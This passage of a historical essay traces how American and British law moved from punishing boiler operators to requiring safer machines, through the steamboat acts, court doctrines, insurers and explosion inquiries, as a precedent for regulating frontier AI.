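# How regulators moved from punishing operators to requiring safer machines, and whether frontier AI will follow

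## Who was blamed for machine accidents, and what the law could do instead

Powered machines have killed and injured people since the first steam engines, and lawmakers have responded in two ways. They can jail the engineer after a boiler bursts, or they can require the boiler to have a safety valve that the engineer can't tie down. A safety valve lets steam out before the pressure gets too high. The U.S. Congress passed both kinds of law for steamboats. In 1838, its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* made it manslaughter, punishable by up to ten years' hard labour, for anyone working on board to cause a death through negligence or inattention. In 1852, Congress allowed inspectors who thought it necessary to take one safety valve out of the crew's control.

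The law can imprison the operator, the person running the machine when it does harm, such as a boiler engineer, brakeman, driver or pilot. It can also require a safer machine, such as a boiler with a safety valve the engineer can't reach. That kind of rule places duties on the owner and on the maker, whoever designs and builds the machine. In several industries, the law punished operators first and required safer machines later, sometimes after decades. Lawmakers now face the same choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The operator of such a model may be an office worker typing a request, and the maker is the company that trained it.

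### Four tools

A state needs little more than a criminal court to punish operators. In 1848, the Maine Legislature set a sentence of two to four years in state prison for any captain or engineer responsible for a fatal boiler explosion.

Civil courts can make someone pay for harm under several kinds of liability. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that somebody failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Under strict liability, fault does not matter. Nineteenth-century carriers of goods, for example, had to pay for lost cargo however careful they had been, unless the loss was caused by an act of God or an enemy attack. Product liability requires a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, including a defect of design. It is important to injured workers in America today because, as Dreier explains in *Beyond Workers' Compensation*, they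 usually cannot sue their employer but can sue the manufacturer of the machine. Their employer instead provides no-fault compensation, a fixed payment for every covered injury with no finding of blame.

Licensing and training are meant to keep bad operators away from the controls. The driving test is the familiar case.

The remaining tool is to require machines to have features that make an ordinary mistake less harmful or impossible. One such feature is an interlock, a device that physically or logically prevents a machine from entering a dangerous state. An interlock on a press, for example, keeps it from closing while its guard is open.

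Courts impose prison sentences and damages after an accident, but the prospect of them can change what people do beforehand. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), a National Academies chapter on safety rules for hazardous industries, gives the example of wet-floor signs, which people may put out for fear of a lawsuit even when no rule requires them.

### Three ways to write a rule about a machine

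Regulators could make night driving safer with three kinds of rule. A design standard requires a particular feature, such as two white headlamps at the front of every car. A performance standard requires a result, such as the driver being able to make out a dark object a hundred metres ahead in a set test, and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. A process duty requires the company to study the dangers of night driving, write down what it will do about them, and review the plan from time to time, without specifying any feature or result.

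Design and performance standards overlap. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, quotes a court that in 1988 saw little difference between requiring a car to have lights and requiring that its driver be able to see in the dark. Process duties differ more from both. The National Academies point out that such rules do not require a firm to adopt any particular safety technology or reach any particular level of safety. Under a process duty for night driving, a carmaker could comply fully, document its compliance, and still sell cars with dim lamps, unless the rule also let a regulator reject its plan.

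An inspector can check a design standard for lamps at a glance, which matters a lot when there are few inspectors, but the standard also fixes in law the kind of lamp available when it was written. A performance standard allows better lamps, but it depends on a test that catches the real danger, and makers can design lamps to pass the test without making them safer. Process duties suit hazards that vary between firms, or that the regulator does not understand well enough to specify or measure. Their persistent weakness is that firms can complete the paperwork without changing anything.

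American policy has leaned towards performance standards since the early 1990s, when a president ordered agencies to prefer them wherever feasible. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, the White House budget office favours them because they let firms find cheaper ways to reach the same goal. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) cites a much earlier example, the Code of Hammurabi, which required a shipbuilder to make the ship "tight" but let him choose how.

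### How the loss stayed with the worker

The operator was often also the victim, in which case being blamed meant losing a lawsuit over the injury. For example, a woman in an American laundry in 1890 might be feeding sheets into a steam-driven mangle with uncovered gears at its side. If a workmate started the machine while she was still straightening a sheet, her sleeve could catch in the gears and she could lose two fingers.

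In principle she has a decent claim. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) explains that employers owed their workers due care, including safe equipment. Later writers on law and economics expressed due care as a formula, under which an employer must take a precaution when it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. Suppose a tin cover costs $5 a year, and without it there is a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of an injury that does $1,000 of harm. The expected loss is $10 a year, so a laundry that does without the cover is negligent. But the employer had three defences, any one of which was enough to defeat the claim.

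Contributory negligence was the defence that the worker had been careless too. A laundry could argue, for example, that an injured worker should have tied back her sleeves. If the court agreed, she got nothing, however careless the laundry had been, because the rule did not divide the loss by share of blame.

If her sleeves were tied back, the laundry could blame the workmate instead. Under the fellow-servant rule, an employer did not pay when one employee's carelessness injured another. The classic American statement of the rule is *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842). Farwell drove a locomotive for two dollars a day. A switchman left a switch in the wrong position, the train derailed, and a wheel crushed Farwell's right hand. The court took the switchman's carelessness as given, though the railroad disputed it. Chief Justice Shaw of Massachusetts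 held that the railroad owed Farwell nothing. Shaw reasoned that Farwell's wages, which were higher than he had earned as a machinist, already paid him for the danger, and that workers could protect themselves by watching one another, reporting the careless, and leaving if the employer took no notice.

In the same opinion, Shaw explained that carriers of goods had to pay for losses without proof of fault because they were best able to guard against them. Later reformers would have accepted that principle, but the disagreement is over who could best prevent accidents at work. Shaw thought the workers could. But it is hard to see what Farwell could have done, from a moving engine, about a switchman whom both sides described as careful and trustworthy.

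If no workmate had been involved and the woman's hand had merely slipped, the laundry would answer that the gears were in plain view when she took the job. This defense is called assumption of risk. The real case closest to hers is *Ennis v. The Maharajah* (1889), decided by the federal District Court in New York. A longshoreman was working a ship's winch whose handle came within three inches of an open cogwheel. His hand slipped, and he lost his thumb and two fingers. Newer winches had a cover over the cogs, and one of the three winches on the ship had one. The judge accepted all this but dismissed the claim because the danger was visible and the man had agreed to work beside it. He noted that many courts expected railways to keep up with new safety inventions to protect passengers, but nobody had ever applied that rule to employees.

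Complaining about a danger did not help an injured worker's case either. In *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co* (1900), a man who painted hatchets told his superintendent that the new drying racks were more likely to drop them, and a hatchet later fell on him. The Massachusetts court, in an opinion by Oliver Wendell Holmes, held that he had accepted the risk by staying in the job. Workers had even less chance of holding the maker of the mangle or the winch liable, because courts then seldom let anyone but the buyer sue over a badly made machine.

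Few injured workers got as far as a judge. Trials could take up to four years, and the witnesses usually worked for the defendant. Fishback and Kantor combined surveys from the early 1900s of men killed at work and found that about 43 percent of the families received nothing from the employer. The average payment, including the families who received nothing, was little more than half a year's earnings. Families might have received even less if the law had been strictly applied. Surveys of accident causes put the employer at fault in anywhere from 0.2 to 47.8 percent of cases, so some employers were probably paying families to whom they legally owed nothing. A range that wide also suggests that the result depended heavily on who classified the accidents. The historian Mark Aldrich argues in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States* (2001) that accidents were so cheap for employers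 that American industry developed its methods with little regard for safety.

### Why blame stopped at the operator, and what can be said for it

The operator is the person nearest the accident and has usually done something, or failed to do something, in the seconds before it. An investigator who stops there has a true but incomplete answer. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, observes that if a system has human operators, they are the most likely to be blamed. In *The Reasons for Accidents*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, she gives the example of railway managers who blamed workers' errors for deaths and injuries during train coupling.

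Blaming the operator is also easier than proving that the machine was badly designed. To convict a steamboat captain under the 1838 act, prosecutors did not have to prove that he had neglected his duty on purpose, as the federal Circuit Court in New York held in *United States v. Farnham* (1853). Showing that the boiler was badly designed would have taken tests on the iron, a theory of why boilers burst and an alternative that worked. Blaming the operator also requires no one else to change anything. The judgment in *The Maharajah* gave the shipowner no reason to cover the cogs on the two old winches, and the company that built them had no reason even to learn of the case.

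Still, operators do make mistakes, and some take risks deliberately. The threat of prison is a reasonable way to deter an engineer from tying down a safety valve to win a race. Aldrich also faults the miners, most of whom were paid by the ton and often neglected safety when it interfered with production. Punishment makes most sense where the harm falls on passengers or passers-by, since an operator who is in no danger himself has less reason to take care. The law-and-economics writers whom Fishback and Kantor review extend the argument to the employer's three defences. They argue that workers who bear the loss will take easy precautions, report careless colleagues, and hold out for higher pay in dangerous jobs, which they can spend on insurance.

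How much of this holds depends on the kind of error. Threats can influence choices but do far less to prevent a slip of the hand, and the longshoreman's own safety already gave him a strong reason to be careful. A congressman made the same point in hearings that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Tiller v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad Co.* (1943), saying that no railway worker loses an arm because he expects a jury to compensate him fully. The argument from wages holds only if workers can afford to turn a job down. Senator Neely, who sponsored the 1939 law that ended assumption of risk for railway workers, thought that with millions unemployed, men would sign any waiver to get work.

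Probably more important for safety, these rules gave the strongest reason for care to the person who could not change the machine. The woman at the mangle depended on her employer to order a cover for the gears, and employers often paid little or nothing for leaving them bare.

### What might have turned the law towards the machine

When lawmakers began regulating machines, they rarely stopped holding operators responsible. The 1852 steamboat act that allowed for a valve beyond the crew's reach also licensed engineers, fined and jailed them for overloading the other valves, and let injured passengers sue them. The manslaughter clause of 1838 is still in force, according to Wikipedia's *Seaman's Manslaughter Statute*, and now covers owners and corporate managers as well. Hundreds of federal standards govern how manufacturers build cars, the National Academies note, while the states still decide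 who may drive and whether they must wear a seat belt. The change to look for in each industry is therefore when a safer machine became compulsory, even if earlier rules stayed in force.

Three main triggers may have helped bring about the shift to requiring safer machines. One is the scale of accidents. Lawmakers may have acted because deaths mounted over the years, or because a single disaster killed many people at once. Some machines killed people for decades before anyone did much about them, and that delay also needs explaining.

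Published figures on the share of accidents attributed to operator error could have supported either punishing operators or requiring safer machines. If nine in ten accidents come from human error, one reader might conclude that operators need more discipline, and another that discipline has not worked and machines must allow for mistakes.

Insurers are the third group that may have pushed for safer machines. An insurer that must pay for boiler accidents has a reason to inspect boilers, charge more to cover unsafe ones, or refuse to cover them. But it can also raise everyone's premiums and leave the boilers as they are, so we need to find out which of these things insurers did and whether the law followed them.

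Other explanations also have to fit the same evidence. One is that a rule arrives once somebody has invented the fix. The longshoreman's case suggests that this explanation is at least incomplete, because the safer winch was already on board.

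## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1838 to 1852

Steamboats carried most of the trade and travel of the Mississippi and Ohio valleys until the railways arrived in the 1850s. They were the first machines that Congress regulated for safety, because their boilers kept exploding. Over about three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on the western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that most of these boats exploded at or near a dock.

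### How a boiler failed at the dock

A western steamboat had as many as seven boilers lying side by side. Each was a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with a fire at one end. Two wide tubes, called flues, carried the hot gases from the fire through the water. The water turned to steam and also kept the iron flues cool enough to stay strong.

The same shaft drove the paddle wheels and the pumps that fed water into the boilers, so the pumps stopped whenever the boat stopped at a landing. The crew kept the fires burning, because raising steam again after each stop would have wasted time, and the water kept boiling away without being replaced. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) puts the normal depth of water above the flues at about one inch, compared with some 14 inches in a locomotive. Once the water fell below the flues, the exposed iron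 overheated and weakened, and normal operating pressure could crush it.

Tilting made this worse. If one side of the boat ran aground at the landing, water drained towards the lower boilers and left the flues on the upper side dry.

The remedy was a pump that could run while the boat was stopped. Rivermen called it the "doctor" because it cured the ills of boilers. It came into wide use only shortly before 1852.

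### The case against the engineers

Most people at the time blamed the engineer. Some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months, and critics accused them of drunkenness, negligence and bad character. Thomas Haldeman, an engineer and captain, wrote in 1830 that barely one engineer in twenty could do the calculation for a safety valve. The number of boats was growing much faster than the number of people who understood steam, so his estimate may have been roughly right.

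Captains raced, and crews hung extra weights on safety valves to get more speed. They also needed high pressure for safety, because a boat that lost power in a swift current could be swept onto rocks or into another boat. Bernhardt notes that such accidents had drowned many more passengers than boilers had killed. An engineer who held the valve down was sometimes choosing the smaller danger. Engineers judged the water level by opening small taps on the boiler, which was unreliable, and glass gauges that stayed clear in steam became practical only around 1850.

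### The Franklin Institute experiments

In February 1830, the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham then agreed to pay about $1,500 for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science. Invention & Technology describes this as the first federal money for private research.

Between 1831 and 1836, a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache tested the popular explanations of boiler explosions. They built a small boiler with glass walls to watch the water inside, and a larger iron one. They also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry.

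The team showed that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, with the hydrogen then exploding, as one theory held. When they injected fresh water into a hot and nearly dry boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. This contradicted the theory that the water would flash into steam at enormous pressure. The team also burst a boiler by raising the pressure slowly, although western rivermen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could do so.

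The evidence that gradually rising pressure could burst a boiler probably mattered most for the law. An inspector could do little about explosions caused by a mysterious gas, but he could measure the pressure in a boiler and how much its iron could hold.

The Institute also studied fusible plugs, which French law already required. These were pieces of metal alloy set into the boiler, meant to melt and release steam or sound an alarm when the boiler got too hot. The team found that steam pressure forced some of the metals out of the alloy, so it no longer melted at the right temperature. Bache suggested enclosing the alloy in a tube to protect it from the pressure while still letting heat reach it.

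The Institute agreed that negligence and incompetence caused many explosions, and it recommended penalties for improper operation as well as inspections and minimum standards for equipment. By 1836, Congress therefore had a case for regulating both the operator and the machine. But the findings spread slowly. Outside the Institute's journal, only 500 copies of the report were printed. In 1851, a federal judge in Ohio was still telling a jury that water thrown against red-hot iron "is immediately converted into gas", and that an explosion generally followed.

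### The Moselle and the 1838 Act

The *Moselle* was reputed to be the fastest boat on the western rivers. Its boilers exploded on 25 April 1838 as it pulled away from a landing near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151, but White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, puts it at 81. *Invention & Technology* reports that only 117 of more than 300 people survived.

The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill that winter, but the House had refused to act on it. The day after the *Moselle* exploded, the mayor of Cincinnati denounced careless operators at a meeting and called on Congress to intervene. The House then acted, and the bill, much of which was about operators, became law on 7 July.

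Besides the manslaughter clause, the act made a burst boiler prima facie evidence of negligence in lawsuits, so a court would presume the owner or crew negligent unless the owner proved otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Steamboat New World v. King* (1854). The rule gave injured passengers a far easier case than Farwell or the longshoreman had, but few people sued, partly because many boat owners had too little money to be worth suing.

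The act's inspections were weak. Twice a year, an inspector had to state whether in his opinion the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but Congress gave him no criteria. The owner applied for the inspection and paid the inspector five dollars. In the *Farnham* case, which the Circuit Court in New York heard in 1853, the judge pointed out that inspectors could not test a boiler under pressure. If they named a safe working pressure, the crew could legally ignore it.

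Congress was already willing to require equipment in 1838. The Act of that year made steamboats carry signal lights at night and use iron rods or chains for steering instead of rope. On the sea and the Great Lakes, they also needed lifeboats and a fire hose. For the boiler, however, the Act mainly required the crew to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped or pay a $200 penalty. Opening the valve lowered the pressure but did not replace the lost water. A failed 1832 bill had come closer to the real problem, since it would have banned keeping up steam at a stop without enough water.

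Prosecutors found the manslaughter clause hard to use. When the *Virginia* exploded at a landing on the Ohio River in March 1849, they charged its engineer, John Taylor (*United States v. Taylor*, Circuit Court, D. Ohio, 1851). Some evidence suggested he was careless. The pilot had seen him reading a pamphlet between the engines about an hour before the explosion, and a three-pound wrench was hanging from a rope on the safety-valve lever. But other witnesses called him a careful man, and one thought that pieces of the boiler looked defective. The prosecutor complained that explosions usually killed the people who could have testified. The jury acquitted Taylor. In *Farnham*, a case about an explosion on the Hudson, the jury could not agree. Two trials are too few to establish a conviction rate, but they show why the threat of prison may have worried engineers less than Congress hoped.

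### The 1852 Act

On 28 July 1852, the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after a race with another boat, and about 85 people died, according to the report of *United States v. Collyer* (Circuit Court, S. D. New York, 1855). Congress passed a new steamboat act on 30 August. It had been consulting western engineers about replacing the 1838 law since 1850, so the fire cannot explain the act's boiler rules, though it may have hurried the vote.

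The U.S. Congress now specified what a passenger steamer's boiler had to be like:

| | 1838 Act | 1852 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler inspection | Every six months, with no criteria | At least yearly, with a pressure test |
| Inspector's pay | $5 from the owner each time | Government salary |
| Water supply | No rule for the pumps | Enough to keep water four inches above the flues, whether moving or stopped |
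| Safety valve | Crew must open it at stops | Inspectors may put one valve out of the crew's control |
| Warning devices | None | Water gauge, steam gauge and fusible alloy |
| Boiler iron | No rule | Stamped wrought-iron plate, with a minimum thickness |
| Engineers | Owner must hire skilled ones | Yearly licence, which inspectors can revoke |
| Penalties for crew | Up to ten years for a negligent death | The same, plus fines and prison for low water or an overloaded valve |

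The water rule was a performance standard that left the choice of pump to the owner. The rule for iron plate was closer to a design standard, and it extended beyond the boat's owner to the plate's manufacturer, who had to stamp each plate with the manufacturer's name, the quality of the iron and where it was made. Anyone who built a steamboat boiler from unstamped iron forfeited $500, and a counterfeit stamp could mean two years in prison.

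An engineer who let the water drop to less than three inches above the flues now risked a $100 fine, and six to eighteen months in prison if the boiler then exploded. The 1838 presumption of negligence seems to have survived. Langlois and colleagues write that the 1852 Act removed it, but the act repealed only earlier provisions that were inconsistent with it. A federal court still treated an explosion as prima facie evidence of negligence in *Posey v. Scoville* (Circuit Court, E. D. Louisiana, 1881).

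White argues that steamboat regulation came from fear of sudden, random death, not from a change in what Americans thought government should do. That fits the timing of the 1838 Act. But fear alone does not determine what a legislature requires, so it does not fully explain why Congress did not take its 1852 approach in 1838. Earlier disasters, in 1824 and 1830, had led to inquiries instead of rules.

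New inventions explain part of the difference. Clear glass gauges and doctor pumps were both spreading around 1850, so Congress was partly requiring what better boats already had. Other parts of the 1852 Act needed no new invention. A Philadelphia committee had recommended a locked safety valve and pressure tests for boilers in 1817, but the state legislature ignored it, and federal law did not require either measure until 35 years later.

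Steamboat owners had also changed their position to some extent. Western owners wanted a new inspection system, partly to stop paying inspectors directly. Owners also supported licences for engineers, which Langlois and colleagues suggest may have been a way to pass the cost of training and selecting engineers on to the government and the engineers themselves. No insurer appears to have played a leading part.

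### What the pressure test could detect

In the new yearly hydrostatic test, inspectors filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times what the boat would be allowed to use. Water barely compresses, so a boiler that fails the test splits or leaks instead of exploding.

The act took as its standard a new boiler 42 inches in diameter, made of good quarter-inch plate, and allowed it a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch (psi). The test pressure was therefore 165 psi. Steam inside a cylinder pulls its wall apart, and the stress in the wall is the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness:

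- at working pressure, 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25 = 9,240 psi
- under test, 165 × 21 ÷ 0.25 = 13,860 psi

Taylor's lawyer had used an equivalent formula at the *Virginia* trial. He assumed that boiler iron could bear 60,000 psi, but also cited experiments in which the average was 45,000 psi. At 45,000 psi, solid plate in the standard boiler was almost five times as strong as working pressure required, and more than three times as strong as the test required.

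But makers riveted boilers together from iron sheets, and every rivet hole removed some iron and gave cracks a place to start. If a seam had only 60 percent of the plate's strength, the margin would drop to about three at working pressure and two under test. A boiler with thin, rusted or badly joined plates could easily have a smaller margin, and the test was a good way to find such boilers.

The test used cold water, so it could not show what would happen when the flues ran dry and the iron overheated. A boiler could pass and still fail at a dock later that day if the pumps stopped, which is why the rules on pumps, gauges and fusible alloy mattered so much.

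The test also protected nobody if the crew then ignored the limit. Bernhardt found that boats usually ran at 175 to 200 psi, and that inspectors after 1852 were satisfied if they could keep them to 170. Even 170 psi was higher than the maximum test pressure in the act. Many boats may therefore have strained their boilers more on an ordinary trip than the inspector had during the test.

### Whether the laws reduced explosions

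The usual view is that the two acts together made steamboats much safer. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a student paper from Harvard, credits them with a dramatic fall in explosions and deaths. Langlois and colleagues tested this with figures for the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They divided explosions by the miles that passengers and crew travelled, then estimated how much of the change in that rate came after each law, allowing for the long-term trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were.

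They found no detectable effect of the 1838 Act. For the 1852 Act, they found a coefficient of −1.049 in a model of the logarithm of the explosion rate. Since e^−1.049 is about 0.35, this means there were about 65 percent fewer explosions per mile travelled than there would otherwise have been. The equivalent reduction for deaths is about 83 percent.

The rates and mileages imply that explosions fell from 103 in the eight years up to 1852 to 47 in the eight years after, even though travel grew by about 70 percent. The timing also fits the 1852 law. The estimated effect disappears if the law is dated to 1848 or 1850 instead, and weakens if it is dated to 1854 or 1856.

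But the method cannot separate the effect of the act from that of other changes around 1852. Doctor pumps and better gauges were already spreading, wrought iron was replacing cast iron at the ends of boilers, and in 1849 the Commissioner of Patents had printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work. The method also cannot show which part of the act helped. Langlois and colleagues give most credit to the pressure test, but the same law began the licensing of engineers, so someone who favored better operators could cite the same numbers as evidence for licensing.

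The data are also thin. With only three to ten explosions a year after 1852, a few more or fewer accidents would change the results considerably. The mileages are estimates, and the death tolls are uncertain, as the *Moselle* shows. The study is also a first draft with some errors, such as two different explosion rates for 1854. David Denault, who wrote the study with two others, had been more sceptical in his own thesis a year earlier. According to Bernhardt, Denault concluded that nobody could show that the inspection service had reduced deaths and injuries, and he gave more credit to government research on the strength of boilers.

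Langlois and colleagues argue that the unregulated system was not failing. Explosions per mile fell by more than 90 percent between 1825 and 1851, before the 1852 Act took effect. They think the government may have helped more by paying for research than by making rules. They were mainly arguing with the historian John Burke, whose 1966 account of the steamboat laws is the best known. Burke held that owners' self-interest had failed to protect the public, and that public outcry and scientists' efforts slowly forced the government to act.

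Their own figures support Burke more than they acknowledge. Most of the improvement came before 1840. From 1850 to 1852, the rate of explosions was only about 8 percent lower than from 1839 to 1841, and the rate of deaths was about 80 percent higher. Boats had become larger and more crowded, so each explosion killed more people. Self-regulation had worked for a time, perhaps because early boilers were so bad that they were easy to improve, but progress seems to have stalled by the late 1840s.

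The benefit of the 1852 Act may also have shrunk with time. Langlois and colleagues calculate that if the earlier trend had continued, the explosion rate would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. The law may have made owners adopt around 1853 what many of them would have adopted later anyway, which would still have saved hundreds of lives.

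### The Evans safety guard

The most disputed steamboat safety device of the 1850s was the safety guard invented by Cadwallader Evans of Pittsburgh. It used fusible alloy to detect overheating and warn the engineer automatically. The 1852 Act required the alloy in every high-pressure boiler but did not name Evans's guard. The Treasury Department, which ran the inspections, promoted the guard and had put it on hundreds of boats by 1855.

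Supporters of the guard included Haldeman, who had seen the *Knoxville* blow up beside his own boat at New Orleans in December 1850. He wanted the law to require the guard on every steamboat, and said he would happily stand over boilers fitted with one. Treasury officials regarded the guard as insurance against incompetent or careless engineers.

The engineers hated the automatic guard. They called it a "humbug" and an "intolerable nuisance", and complained that it took away control of their own machinery. They had a case, since an engineer fighting a strong current might need extra steam just when the guard would stop him from using it. The guard also apparently did not work well, and government chemists spent years trying to make an alloy that melted at the right temperature.

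The engineers had allies among the new inspectors, many of whom were practical engineers too. Open opposition broke out in 1859, and by the early 1860s the inspectors had quietly dropped the guard. The pressure test lasted much longer. In *Posey*, the court found that failing to retest a boiler after replacing a burnt plate was negligent. The test took place once a year and interfered very little with the engineer's work, but the guard interfered on every trip and so needed to be far more reliable than it was.

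### The Sultana and the 1871 Act

On 27 April 1865, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. An estimated 1,700 or more died, making it the deadliest maritime disaster in American history.

The 1852 Act let inspectors reject an unsafe boiler and order repairs. Where a boat's certificate limited the number of passengers, the owner had to forfeit the fare and ten dollars for each passenger over the limit. Despite these rules, the *Sultana* sailed with a badly repaired boiler and far more people than it was built to carry. Local inspectors still did most of the enforcement, which varied from one district to the next.

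In 1871, Congress brought the local inspectors under a central Steamboat Inspection Service, with uniform rules for boilers, hulls and equipment. It also extended licensing to captains and mates. Operators continued to take much of the blame. In 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* argued that a well-made boiler was not especially dangerous, so nine-tenths of explosions must be due to gross culpability.

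The steamboat acts did not cover boilers on land. Those were left to a private company, Hartford Steam Boiler, which was founded, according to Design World, the year after the *Sultana* exploded.

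## Factory boilers, insurers and the engineers' code, 1866 to 1915

American factories, mills and laundries had far more boilers than steamboats did. In 1869, Scientific American estimated that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one afloat, and said that state supervision amounted to almost nothing. Hartford Steam Boiler sold owners inspection and insurance together.

### How Hartford insured a boiler

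Young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, began discussing boiler explosions in 1857 in a group called the Polytechnic Club. On 30 June 1866 they founded a boiler insurance company, now called HSB. According to HSB, they reasoned that insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee good inspections. The idea of combining inspection with insurance came from England, where a company had done so in 1859, as Fitch explains in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916).

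An owner who wanted insurance first had to let a Hartford inspector examine the boiler. If it was in bad condition, the owner had to repair it before the company would insure it, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869). The inspector then came back at intervals, and an owner who refused an inspection lost the insurance.

At first, Hartford charged between 1 and 1.5 percent of the insured sum each year, with higher rates for higher steam pressures. A plant with two boilers at 80 psi and $4,000 of cover paid $40. About half of the premiums went on inspection. By 1916 insurers had a better way to set the price, and Fitch gives this formula for the yearly premium in dollars:

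2M + N(25 + 0.10M) + L

M is the cover in thousands of dollars, N is the number of boilers, and L adjusts for the district, because inspectors had to travel further in some parts of the country. For two boilers and $4,000 of cover, the premium is $58.80 plus L. Of the $58.80, $50 pays for inspection and the insurer's expenses and only $8.80 for expected losses, so the owner of a small plant was mostly paying for visits from an engineer.

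Hartford also recorded what its inspectors found. Scientific American published the figures for January 1871 that March in *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*. Inspectors examined 1,030 boilers that month, but only 363 of them internally. They reported 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, or about one dangerous defect for every six boilers. These totals are a little doubtful because the defects listed by category add up to 593, of which 155 were dangerous.

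Hartford's inspectors checked operators as well as machines. They found 47 fractures, 40 overloaded safety valves and 54 faulty pressure gauges, some of which read 15 pounds too low. One inspector had to use a hammer and chisel to break up eight inches of hardened sediment in a boiler that the engineer claimed to have cleaned three days earlier. Two other engineers lost their jobs for being drunk on duty.

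Hartford's inspectors collected more information than any single factory owner could have. Fitch cites totals from *The Locomotive*, Hartford's magazine, showing that they found nearly 1.7 million defects from 1906 to 1915, about 184,000 of them dangerous. In 1915, scale and corrosion were among the most common of some 179,000 defects. Inspectors found only 412 cases of low water and 1,489 overloaded safety valves that year, but the count of overloaded valves may be too low, because engineers who expected an inspection had a strong reason to remove the extra weights beforehand.

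### Why boilers suited an insurer

Boilers exploded often enough that an insurer could set premiums and learn within a few years whether they covered its losses. Hartford's records show 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881).

Inspectors could also find many of the causes in advance. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), listed 1,046 explosions, mostly British, and assigned a cause to 649 of them:

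| Cause | Explosions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worn-out or corroded boiler | 145 | 22% |
| Too much pressure, for example from a wedged safety valve | 137 | 21% |
| Faulty construction or overdue repairs | 125 | 19% |
| Collapse of internal tubes, usually because they were too weak | 119 | 18% |
| Low water, scale or a badly set boiler | 114 | 18% |
| Lightning, fire and other outside causes | 9 | 1% |

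Worn boilers, faulty construction and weak tubes account for 60 percent of the explosions, and a competent inspector had a good chance of spotting all three. Marten was chief engineer of a boiler insurer, so he had an interest in showing that inspection was useful, and he admitted that many of the assigned causes were probably wrong. But even if the engineer was to blame for every case of overpressure and low water, those cases make up only 39 percent. That is hard to reconcile with Scientific American's claim that gross culpability caused nine-tenths of explosions, unless many of the culprits were owners and builders.

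Explosions at different factories were also largely independent, so an insurer with thousands of clients would rarely have to pay many of them at once. Insurers of AI risk may be less able to count on this. Boilers standing side by side could explode together, as 36 did at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894. Insurers limited their losses by capping the cover, which for many years averaged about $5,000 per boiler.

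A bad design could cause boilers to fail at many sites, but usually one at a time. Marten describes rows of boilers in which one after another collapsed because the tubes had no strengthening rings. An insurer that kept records had time to notice such a pattern and ask for the rings.

Hartford's early policies covered boilers, machinery and buildings, which were expensive to replace whoever was at fault, so the business did not depend on courts making employers pay injured workers. Cover for deaths and injuries came later.

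### Britain investigates explosions

Britain began with inspection alone. As Bartrip recounts in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, the engineer William Fairbairn set up an association of steam users in Manchester in 1855. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. Fairbairn wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The association thought insurance would make owners careless, but it lost so much business to insurers that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

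Parliament considered compulsory inspection several times. In 1869, directors of one boiler insurer went to London to lobby against a bill, which its sponsors then withdrew. A select committee rejected compulsory inspection in 1871, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. The select committee's chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association.

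Trade unions wanted the government to examine and certify the people who tended boilers, because they thought misuse caused more explosions than bad construction did. They also suspected insurers of opposing certificates for fear of selling fewer policies.

In the early 1880s a boiler explosion at Batley in Yorkshire killed 16 people. The owner had put a large stone on the safety valve to raise the pressure. The coroner's jury called it an accident, but after a government inquiry a court sentenced him to a year in prison for manslaughter, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

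The *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882* (Irish Statute Book) gave owners 24 hours to report an explosion to the Board of Trade, a government department. The Board could then order a formal investigation by at least two commissioners, including an engineer and a lawyer. The act did not require boilers to be inspected or built in a particular way. Its sponsor, Hugh Mason, was president of the Manchester association. In the Commons debate of 9 March 1882 (Hansard), Captain Aylmer, a member of Parliament, argued that most explosions happened because the people in charge of the boilers were incompetent, and proposed requiring them to hold a certificate. The Commons voted the proposal down.

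The investigations produced much better evidence about causes than coroners' juries had. The Board of Trade report for 1913–14 attributes 20 of its 68 explosions to corrosion or deterioration, 19 to defective design or excessive working pressure, 12 to bad workmanship, material or construction, and only nine to ignorant or neglectful attendants. By that count, operator error caused 13 percent of the explosions, although the report also covers steam pipes, bakers' ovens and other equipment that Aylmer probably did not have in mind.

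### Whether insurance made boilers safer

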